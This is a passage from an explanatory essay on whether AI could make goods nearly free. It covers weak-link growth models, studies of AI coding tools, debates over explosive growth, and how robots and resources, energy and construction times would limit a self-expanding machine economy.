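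The measured decline in research productivity happened despite computers, gene sequencing and internet search, all of which made researchers more productive. New tools would have to raise productivity considerably more than those did, and across most of science and engineering. AlphaFold is also a favourable case, because biologists already had a large set of known structures to train it on and a clear way to check its answers, and many research problems have neither.

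The economic evidence is still limited. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) reports that the IMF said in October 2026 that it "remains to be seen" whether surging demand for AI will deliver faster productivity growth. The IMF's forecasts include a boost from AI investment, but spending on data centres can raise GDP before anyone learns whether the AI makes other work more productive.

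Some advocates of caution about AGI argue that developers should concentrate on specialised AI tools instead. They think these tools can discover drugs, drive vehicles and run factories without the dangers of a machine that pursues its own goals. If they are right, giving up AGI would slow progress somewhat, but society would still get most of the eventual benefits. In the most ambitious version of this proposal, tools do nearly all mental and physical work, and a few people in each company set the tools' goals.

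Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the idea most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He questioned the assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent with long-term goals. Companies mostly build AI for particular tasks, and he expected this to continue as the systems improved, producing a large collection of services that each do a bounded job. One service might design a circuit while another checked the design for faults. People could combine services to do work that none could do alone.

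### When narrow tools add up to general AI

Drexler's collection of services would also include services that develop new ones. If someone needed a task done and no tool existed for it, the system could produce one with little human help. He called this arrangement "comprehensive AI services" and described it in his subtitle as a form of general intelligence.

The main difficulty with treating specialised tools as an alternative to AGI is that AGI is defined by what work AI can do, whether one program does that work or ten thousand programs share it. A collection of tools broad enough to replace nearly all human mental work is AGI by that definition. Reaching the near-free standard with such tools would therefore mean building general AI, so it would not show that abundance is possible without it.

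Defenders of the tool-based approach can reply that they object to machines that choose their own goals, and that a set of services could have all the abilities of AGI without doing so. This distinction is important for safety but matters less for output, because a robot that builds a house on request adds as much to the housing supply as one that decides to build it. People might also have to supervise the tools more closely to keep them from acting on their own, which would use up some of the labour saved.

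The approaches lead to different results when the set of tools is incomplete. Suppose a firm's software handles every routine order, but people have to step in when a supplier goes bankrupt or a customer asks for something new. The firm has automated most of its work but still needs people to handle unplanned tasks. An economy built this way could become rich enough to meet the affluence standard even if people still had many jobs to do. It would meet the near-free standard only if few such jobs remained, or if they did not hold back the rest of the economy.

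## Why automating most tasks is not enough

The jobs that remain after automation hold back an economy more when other work can't make up for them. If a restaurant buys a machine that cooks meals instantly but still has only two waiters, it can serve only as many meals as those two can carry. The waiters' task is a weak link, an essential task that is hard to improve and therefore limits total output however productive the other tasks become.

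Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), thinks automating intelligence could well accelerate growth, but that weak links are likely to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert matrices quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also warns that weak links could make the dangers of AI arrive sooner, because an attacker only has to damage one link, such as the financial system.

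### Output when every task is essential

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this idea into a model of the whole economy. Their paper is a draft from March 2026, and they warn that its numbers may change. They treat production as a long list of tasks and combine them like this:

Y = [Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and αᵢ is the task's importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, both exponents are negative and every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3.

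For example, an economy might have two equally important tasks that each produce 1 unit, with total output also equal to 1. If machines raise one task's output to 10 units, total output rises to 1.343. Raising that task's output to infinity would bring the total only to 1.346.

To find the most that automation could add, Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some group of tasks. In a competitive economy, the share of total costs that goes to task j is

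sⱼ = αⱼ × (Yⱼ/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

and the shares of all tasks add up to 1. Let s be the combined share of the tasks that machines take over. As the output of those tasks goes to infinity, their terms in the production function shrink to zero. The other tasks' terms remain, and they make up 1 − s of the original sum. Raising 1 − s to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the gain:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

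With σ at 0.3, the exponent is 3/7, or about 0.43.

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by 0.9%. The 2% covers only software publishers and leaves out programmers at banks or shops, but even a 5% share would raise output by only 2.2%.

Jones and Tonetti then consider all cognitive work that a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of this, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work. Making this third of the economy infinitely productive would raise output by 19% (18% in the paper). If unlimited automation covered 95% of the economy, output would be about 3.6 times as high. That is slightly less than the fourfold rise needed, by Malerba and Oswald's estimate, to bring every poorer country up to Denmark's level.

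These gains are small partly because the formula keeps the number of people doing the remaining tasks fixed. Suppose every displaced cognitive worker took up physical work and did it as well as the people already there. Labour in physical tasks would double and, with the same machines, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. The difference is far larger when 95% of tasks are automated. If people initially did every task and then all moved into the last 5%, each remaining task would have twenty times as many workers, and output would rise 72-fold.

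The larger figures are upper limits, because accountants cannot quickly become electricians, and some never could. The smaller figures are closer to what would happen in the first few years. Over decades, the model allows for much bigger gains than its best-known examples suggest, provided people keep working.

### Baumol's cost disease

The remaining human work also becomes more expensive relative to everything else. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s with the example of live music. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet today as they did in Beethoven's time. Their pay has risen anyway, because otherwise they would have left for jobs in which productivity was rising. A concert has therefore become more expensive relative to a shirt or a clock. The same happens to any service that consists mainly of somebody's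 time.

American prices show the pattern. Between 2000 and 2022, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index rose by about 75%. Hospital services and college tuition roughly tripled in price, and child care more than doubled. Toys became about 70% cheaper and televisions more than 95% cheaper, although part of the drop in television prices comes from an adjustment for better screens.

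Cost disease cannot explain all of this. The price of a service that takes as much labour as before should rise about as fast as wages, and average hourly pay only about doubled over the period. Child care prices fit that prediction fairly well, but hospital and college prices rose faster, so something else must also have been pushing them up.

Regulation could be one weak link. The economist Eli Dourado argued in *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023) that AI might do little for productivity because rules and local opposition hold back some of the largest sectors, including housing, energy, transport and health. An AI system could design a block of flats in minutes, but the builder might still wait as long as ever for planning permission. This constraint can remain even when a machine is able to do the work, though a government could remove it without new technology.

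Cost disease does not make a society poorer. If factories need fewer people each year, a country can afford more manufactured goods and more nursing, even as nursing takes up a growing share of its spending. So a society can meet the affluence standard even if services are expensive. It can't meet the near-free standard, because an hour of a nurse's time always takes an hour of somebody's work. In the model, if people always have to do some of the tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which they improve at those tasks.

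### How much automation added to past growth

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation has contributed to growth since 1950. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, because machines keep improving at the task much faster than people would have.

They express this as an equation for growth in total factor productivity:

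productivity growth = z + ℓ + s_K × (k − ℓ)

Here k is how fast machines improve at the tasks they do, ℓ is how fast people improve at theirs, and z covers everything else. The capital share, s_K, is the fraction of income that goes to owners of machines and other capital. Machines' faster improvement counts only in proportion to that share.

In American private business, productivity grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that z and ℓ together added nothing to this growth or slightly reduced it, and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The data already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate today would be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than one from 1950 if neither had a computer.

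They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that the capital share would have fallen almost to zero (it was actually 42% in 2023). Further improvements in machines would then have added almost nothing. By this calculation, at least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened.

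That figure depends on knowing which tasks machines did in each decade, and no official statistics record this. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature, list the essential tasks in each sector, and estimate how far firms had automated each one. For private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

The results are sensitive to their inputs. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines' advantage over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for lost growth in that case. Changing σ to 0.1 lowers the lost growth from 87% to 57%, while changing it to 0.5 raises it to 134%, which would mean that productivity fell. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), notes on a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation.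 The idea that growth came from extending machines to new tasks is plausible, but the 87% should not be relied on heavily until somebody has checked the task data by other means.

### Evidence from software development

Software development is a good place to look for weak links because AI coding tools have improved quickly and every stage of the work leaves a record. Developers save changes in small batches called commits and group these into pull requests, which colleagues review before adding the code to the product. Eventually, the developers publish a finished version, called a release.

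In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub as they adopted three generations of coding tools. The first generation suggested code as the developer typed, the second consisted of agents that worked alongside the developer, and the third consisted of agents that worked alone. For most of their estimates, they compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

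The three generations together raised commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. The releases figure includes no contribution from agents that work alone, because Demirer and colleagues could not isolate one.

Even the extra releases did not lead to more use. Before 2025, developers were adding 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store. By April 2026 they were adding about 100,000 a month, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them. If the problem is time, users' attention is a weak link that better coding tools cannot remove.

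Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the measured gains may reflect busy periods that would have happened anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a popular tool that does not use AI, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, too small an increase to explain a rise of 180%. Long-term trends can also be mistaken for effects of AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that new packages for the programming language Python now get 13 updates in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. But the increase was under way by 2019, before modern coding tools existed.

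Demirer and colleagues also fitted a weak-links model, which they describe as highly stylised, to their results for the earliest tools. They estimated σ at about 0.25, close to the value Jones and Tonetti use. With the estimates from this model, unlimited output at one stage could raise output at the next by at most 59%. Agents exceeded this limit, increasing the amount of code more than eightfold and the number of files edited almost threefold. This is probably because agents help with the later stages as well as with writing code. The position of the weak link therefore changes as the tools improve.

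*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents such a change inside one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Among the 802 developers studied, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier level. The paper's more cautious estimate of AI's effect, which removes changes that affected all developers in the same month, is a 1.46-fold rise.

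Reviewing the code then became the constraint. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. After the goal was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to approval.

The company responded by moving much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo faulty changes more often, though that measure would not capture slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands.

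This supports the weak-links model over a period of months, because human review slowed the work once code became plentiful. But the company had automated much of the reviewing within a year, so this weak link did not last long. It may also have accepted less careful checking. The setting was also unusually favourable because the company put no limit on its spending on AI tools. Both studies end in spring 2026, and newer tools may do better.

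### Objections and replies

The most important dispute is over σ, because the results depend heavily on it. The table shows how many times larger output would be if machines became infinitely productive at different shares of the economy and the rest stayed fixed.

| σ | Software (2%) | Cognitive work (one-third) | 95% of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
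| 0.7 | 1.05 | 2.6 | about 1,090 |

At σ = 1, no task is essential, and unlimited automation of even one task would make output infinite.

Jones and Tonetti defend their low value with estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. One literature review finds an average of 0.3, and two other papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, because firms can also replace labour with capital by automating more tasks. That makes 0.7 a reasonable upper limit but doesn't prove that the value is 0.3, and the table shows how much the results differ between the two.

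The history of computers is better evidence that σ is below 1. If computing could easily substitute for other tasks, its falling price should have led firms to spend a growing share of their money on it. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms now use vastly more computing power and pay a smaller share of income for it, as the weak-links model predicts. AI might substitute for other work far better than earlier computers did, but that amounts to saying that AI will automate the other work.

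Much of the disagreement is about how long weak links last. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously constrain growth. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, far above even Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. That view is compatible with the formula, which gives the effect of automating a set of tasks but not when they will be automated.

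Another objection is that the list of tasks is fixed, while inventions often make a task unnecessary instead of automating it. Shipping containers, for example, spared dockers from handling each crate separately. Jones and Tonetti reply that tasks in their model are broad and that inventions provide new procedures for doing them. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. In the same way, a container would be a new procedure for loading a ship.

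This answers the theoretical objection but leaves a problem with the data. The instructions to ChatGPT, reprinted in the paper, limited the list to tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today. The list therefore leaves out work that machines have made unnecessary, which understates automation. It also leaves out newer jobs, many of which people do, and this overstates automation. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

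New goods are harder to include in the model. The formula measures the gain from AI by the share of today's costs that AI could remove, but a cure for dementia would be valuable even though nobody spends anything on it now. Such a good cannot easily be added as an extra task, because when every task is essential, adding one can lower output, whereas a new product should make people better off. Jones and Tonetti explored a version in which new varieties of goods can appear, but they leave it for future research because they say it is much more complicated and gives many of the same predictions.

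Their best reply is that new goods have weak links of their own. A cure for dementia would need clinical trials, which require volunteers and time to produce results. The App Store figures also suggest that many new products can add little if people do not use them. Still, some new goods could be worth far more than they cost to make, so the formula probably understates AI's benefits to consumers.

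### How much work would be left

The worked cases show why impressive AI could at first add little to total output. Most economists' estimates for the next decade fall within a modest range. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth and another of 0.7 points.

The same model implies that the largest gains come near the end of automation. The next table starts from Jones and Tonetti's estimates for 2023, when machines did 81% of tasks and capital received 42% of income. Its figures are for a case in which machines become infinitely productive at every task they do and people can move freely among the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti do not report these figures, which follow from their equations with σ set to 0.3.

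| Share of tasks that machines do | Output if everyone works as much as now | Work needed for today's output, if a full week is 35 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.3 times | 28 hours |
| 90% | 3.2 times | 11 hours |
| 95% | 8.5 times | 4 hours |
| 99% | 85 times | 25 minutes |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 81% to 90% multiplies output by 2.5, while raising it from 95% to 99% multiplies output by 10. This happens because workers crowd into the remaining tasks, each of which was holding back everything else. The figures are generous because they ignore limits on energy and materials and the difficulty of retraining, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers.

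Partial automation is promising for the affluence standard, because an economy could become several times richer than today's while people still did 5% or 10% of the tasks. With 90% of tasks automated, people could instead keep today's output and work less than Keynes's fifteen-hour week, though past experience suggests that many would prefer the extra income.

The near-free standard requires almost complete automation. If 95% of tasks were automated and the remaining work were shared equally, people could have today's goods for about four hours' work a week. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping someone with dementia through a confused night. Not everyone can do these jobs, so some people would work full time and their services would be expensive. Most of their examples require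 physical presence, so AGI without capable robots would leave them to people.

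## What full automation does to output

Once machines can do every task that people do, an economy can build its own workers. Today, firms with money to invest can build more factories, but they cannot manufacture people to staff them. Each extra machine therefore adds less output than the last unless workers become more productive, as they have in rich countries, by about 2% a year. Under full automation, a firm that needs more labour can buy robots and computers made in factories run by other robots and computers.

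Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show what this does to growth. In the simplest case, once machines far outnumber workers, output is A × K. Here K is the stock of machines and other capital, and A is the yearly output from each unit of it. Since that output can itself be machines, A is also the number of machines one machine can build in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate

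g = s × A − d

Full automation does not by itself change the share of output invested (s) or the output per unit of capital (A). *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the American capital stock at $70 trillion, roughly two and a half times GDP, so a unit of capital now yields about 0.4 units of output. With 20% of output invested and 5% of capital wearing out each year, growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, which is the world's current rate. With half of output invested and one unit of output per unit of capital, growth is 0.5 × 1 − 0.05, or 45%. Raising either number alone gives 15%.

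Full automation therefore makes explosive growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. Still, investment and output per machine could well both rise. People have little reason to invest much more today because new factories would lack workers, but they would have good reason to if a machine could earn back its cost within a year. Output per machine would rise if factories ran day and night or if the machines improved. If it keeps rising, growth accelerates. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next.

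This could begin once machines can make more machines, even if people still do some jobs. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which people still work in consumer industries. Consumption then grows at α times the growth rate of the capital stock, where α is capital's share of income in those industries. If α is one-third and the capital stock grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by about 10%. Such an economy could meet the affluence standard quickly, but not the near-free one.

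### Three arguments for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when annual world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. In a review they have since revised, they give three arguments for expecting explosive growth.

The most ambitious one adds research to the equation above. Doubling the stock of machines doubles the number of factories and also the resources available for finding new ideas, which every factory can then use. Ideas get harder to find, so the question is whether the extra research is enough to matter. In the notation used earlier for the idea production function, growth accelerates if

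β + λ / (1 − φ) > 1

where β measures how strongly output responds to capital when technology stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.32 for the second term from Bloom and colleagues' estimates, so β only has to exceed 0.68. If β is 1, doubling the capital eventually multiplies output by about 2.5, and each doubling comes sooner than the last.

Erdil and Besiroglu think history supports this account. For thousands of years, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. This feedback loop ended when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and machines that can replace researchers would restart it. They concede that economic records for the distant past are poor, and that institutions may have mattered more than population size.

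Another argument does without new ideas altogether. Suppose the economy simply builds AI workers as fast as it can afford them. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would grow by more than 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The cost estimate is based on the computing power of the human brain, with a best guess of 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices, that comes to about $15,000 per worker, and the economy would need to invest 20% of its output. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all of its output. Chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years, so the higher cost would fall to the lower one in a little over eight years.

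The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and treats wear as negligible, though the price estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years. With wear of around 30% a year, the required investment doubles to 40% of output, a rate that some East Asian countries have reached. It is also unclear who would use all this output, since AI workers are not extra consumers and each person would have to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology.

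The last argument does not require full automation. If machines took over 90% of tasks and everyone moved to the remaining 10%, output would rise 100-fold with σ at 0.5, or 27-fold with Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3. A one-off rise of that size could produce explosive growth for a while, but only if it came quickly. Spread evenly over twenty years, the two increases would mean growth of 26% and 18% a year respectively. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of their arguments, partly because it treats machine labour as unlimited. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time of writing could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

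### Regulation, scarce inputs and missing tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine objections, and rate each one either unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

Governments could limit the training of AI systems or forbid their use in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They point out that England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers got both out, and by the 1840s the government had given up. This example is only partly relevant, because England was eager to use the machines itself. Rules against using a technology at home, such as restrictions on building, have often lasted for decades.

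Scarce physical inputs are a more general worry. Investment can produce more machines but not more land, and some other input may prove equally hard to expand. Growth rates rose about thirtyfold after the first farming societies before slow population growth became a constraint. Treating that as one bottleneck per thirtyfold acceleration, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up by another factor of ten. They settle on a lower figure because the resources they can identify still leave a lot of room for growth.

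If some tasks take much longer to automate than others, the gains might arrive too slowly to count as explosive. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would mean growth of only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the longest the transition could take. Over 40 years, the same rise would average 26% a year, but growth would be much faster towards the end, when machines took over the tasks that had been limiting output.

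People might also keep some work for themselves. They still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better, and they may insist on supervising AI systems they do not trust. If a quarter of tasks stayed with people and σ were one-third, output would rise eightfold, which would count as explosive only if it happened within about eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu think both numbers are pessimistic, but they accept that together they could plausibly prevent explosive growth.

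Several objections to explosive growth can together raise serious doubt even if each is unlikely to be right. If five independent objections each had a 15% chance of being right, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was. Erdil and Besiroglu think the actual objections are partly correlated, because very capable AI would help to overcome all of them, and this lowers the combined chance. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low.

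### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

The economist Matt Clancy holds roughly the view they call unreasonable. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate that the magazine Asterisk published in June 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu estimated the probability that AI able to do most or all human tasks would lead to growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu put it at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%. Ten years of 20% annual growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress.

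Clancy's main evidence is that automation has been going on for more than a century without speeding up growth. He explains this with a model in which inventing new technology requires every task on a long list. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, which frees 1% of researchers to help with the rest. If each task also becomes 1% harder every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches 100%.

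Besiroglu replied that AI would differ from earlier machines on both counts. Engineers had to design each one for a small part of production and rearrange the work around it, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system could take over many tasks at once. Developers can also improve AI partly by buying more computing power, which they can expand far faster than the supply of engineers.

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the spread of AI, though he did not think any single one would be decisive. Robots might not work well enough, or some raw material might run short. An AI system might have to learn a trade at the speed of an apprentice because nobody had recorded the necessary data. Crops take time to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, and many professions require a licence. In politics and advertising, rivals might use AI mainly to cancel out each other's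 efforts.

Besiroglu thought people could shorten many of these delays by running experiments side by side. A company might launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of testing one, redesigning it and trying again the next year. He also said a scarce material would limit growth only if it were vital, hard to replace even with advanced technology, and impossible to supply in much larger amounts. Clancy called many of these answers speculative. Besiroglu ended by saying that any probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable.

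The historical evidence favours Clancy's view as long as people still do some essential tasks, but it is a poor guide to full automation, because no economy has ever been fully automated. His own model implies that full automation would end the historical pattern of growth. The two disagree mostly about whether automation will get that far and how long it will take, and much of the answer depends on the automation of physical work.

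### AGI with and without robots

AGI confined to computers could design a factory, order its parts and tell the builders what to do, but people would still have to build it. Machines could not multiply faster than people could make and maintain them, so the growth equation would not apply. The gain in output would be closer to the 19% to 48% calculated earlier for unlimited cognitive work, plus any gain from better technology.

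This situation might not last. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI system that can do every remote job could also operate a robot. He reasons that jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and an ability to predict how objects move. He notes that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to perform surgery and build underwater structures. These machines can do skilled work when a person controls them, so robots mostly lack a good enough controller.

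That is a good reason to expect robots to follow AGI. But remote control has been worthwhile mainly where a person could not be present, so it does not show that robots can match people's speed and cost at plumbing or nursing. Erdil and Besiroglu say they do not know how much robots with adequate control of their movements would cost.

Robots in 2026 fall well short of this. The International Federation of Robotics reports that factories install a little over half a million industrial robots a year, but most of these repeat movements that engineers have programmed. General-purpose robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, compares their dexterity in unfamiliar settings to that of "an extremely drunk person". The paper estimates that manufacturers were making perhaps 10,000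 humanoid robots a year. Binder still describes production in August 2026 as near zero compared with what an automated economy would need.

Prices for humanoid robots vary widely. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, while the best cost about $100,000, according to the Forethought paper. Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

Even an expensive robot could quickly earn back its cost if it worked as well as a person. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. The robot would pay for itself in six weeks. The Forethought paper assumes a $100,000 robot that does work worth $250,000 a year, with $25,000 in annual running costs, and calculates a payback time of less than six months. Both figures use today's wages, but as robots multiplied, their work would sell for less and later robots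 would take longer to pay for themselves.

Mass production should also make robots cheaper. If robot prices followed the same pattern as solar panel prices, they would fall by about 97.5% as the total number of robots ever made grew 100,000-fold. But solar power took nearly half a century to grow that much.

A smaller increase could still transform industry. Mining, manufacturing and construction employ about a quarter of the world's workers, or roughly 900 million people. If each robot did the work of four people by running day and night, about 200 million robots could replace them all. Reaching that number would take eleven doublings from a starting total of about 100,000 humanoids, which is the Forethought paper's rough assumption.

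### How fast factories could multiply

The Forethought paper gives a simple example of an industry that expands itself. New factories and power stations usually take one to three years to build. Suppose an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of factories are doing this while the rest make goods for people. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

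Living things copy themselves much faster. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, duckweed in under two days, and one species of bacterium in less than ten minutes, so no law of physics rules out very rapid self-copying, even for something with a brain and limbs. But these rates are poor evidence about factories, because flies grow from food that already contains most of the chemicals they need. A robot needs steel, motors and computer chips, each with a long supply chain, and nobody knows how to build one that grows like a fly. The Forethought paper offers these rates only as an indication of what might be possible.

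Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the most detailed estimate for ordinary factories. He used American government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and added data on how much equipment each one needs and how quickly it wears out. From these he calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced. He then added costs and delays one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times for output, in years.

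| What the estimate includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, as in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| + cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| + dearer mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| + construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| + consumption by households | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The slowest case, a doubling every three years, means growth of about 26% a year, far faster than any rich country has ever grown but slightly below Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold. None of the estimates accounts for better technology. They also include some costs that exist only because people work in the factories, such as offices and drivers' cabs.

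These rates describe an economy already arranged for growth. Machinery would make up 17% of output and construction about 20%, compared with 1% and 5% in the United States today. The transition would take years. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and builders.

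Computer chips could slow the process further. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that the most advanced chip factories might be the real constraint, since they are very complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he acknowledged that he had not studied them in detail and that his broad industry categories might hide the problem.

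Another reader asked who would buy so much, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others suggested that governments could keep factories busy with an arms race. Making more weapons would not bring anyone closer to abundance, so rapid physical growth alone is not enough. Demand should be less of a problem in the early years, because billions of people still lack decent homes and basic services.

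This research comes from a fairly small circle. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, which funded Erdil and Besiroglu's review and employed Clancy when it was called Open Philanthropy. Clancy's scepticism suggests that the funder does not dictate the conclusions, but the estimates are not fully independent of each other.

### Energy, minerals, land and construction time

Land would slow a growing machine economy only slightly at first. People have built on about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources, including land, receive less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5%, output would rise in proportion to K^0.95, and a tenfold increase in machines would lower output per machine by 11%. Growth would eventually settle at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital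 receives a third of income and labour the rest. This depends on people finding ways to use land more intensively. If they could not, land's share of income would keep rising and growth would stop.

Energy allows considerable expansion, though less than some estimates suggest. According to the Forethought paper, capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans would let people use a hundred times as much energy as now, but this assumes strong sunlight and almost perfect conversion into useful energy. At 10 watts per square metre, the average used earlier for solar farms, a hundredfold increase would need about 130 million square kilometres, nearly nine-tenths of all land. A tenfold increase would need about 9%.

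Nuclear reactors would need much less space, but they release heat. Supplying a hundred times present energy use from reactors would add at least 2.6 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is roughly the net warming effect of human activity so far.

Copper is the main concern among metals. The Forethought paper calculates that its hundredfold expansion of solar power would take 20 billion tonnes, about three times all the copper that geologists have found or expect to find in usable deposits. It suggests extracting the rest from ordinary rock, which contains about 0.006% copper. That looks very expensive based on Binder's figures, because below about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside other minerals, and separating them is thought to take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

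Aluminium is a better solution because it is abundant and already carries electricity in most overhead power lines. Binder estimates that copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne in an economy ten times the present size. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow total growth only slightly.

Oil would run short sooner, since building four times today's capital stock with present methods would use up most of the remaining supply. Coal could replace some of it, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. If plants ran around the clock, switching to clean electricity would lengthen the economy's doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.4 with nuclear power or 1.5 with solar power and batteries, not counting construction delays and consumption. The solar figure is based on only four hours of battery storage, which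 Binder agrees is not enough. If half the output available for growth went to households, the solar-powered economy would double about every three years.

Construction time matters more than most of the minerals. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout the work, so the average delay before they become useful is about half the construction time. Binder assumes this delay is six months for buildings. With a two-year delay, output would take 1.4 years to double instead of 0.9, even if equipment arrived instantly and households consumed nothing. Robots could shorten the building work by working through the night, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for planning permission.

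## What makes a takeoff slow or fast

Even an automated factory would take months or years to build another one, but developers can change AI software in days and copy it in minutes. Automating AI research may therefore be the fastest way to transform the economy, if AI systems can do that research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

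Good assumed that each machine would improve on the last one enough to keep the process going. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability, AI research slows down even when machines do all of it.

### When AI research speeds itself up

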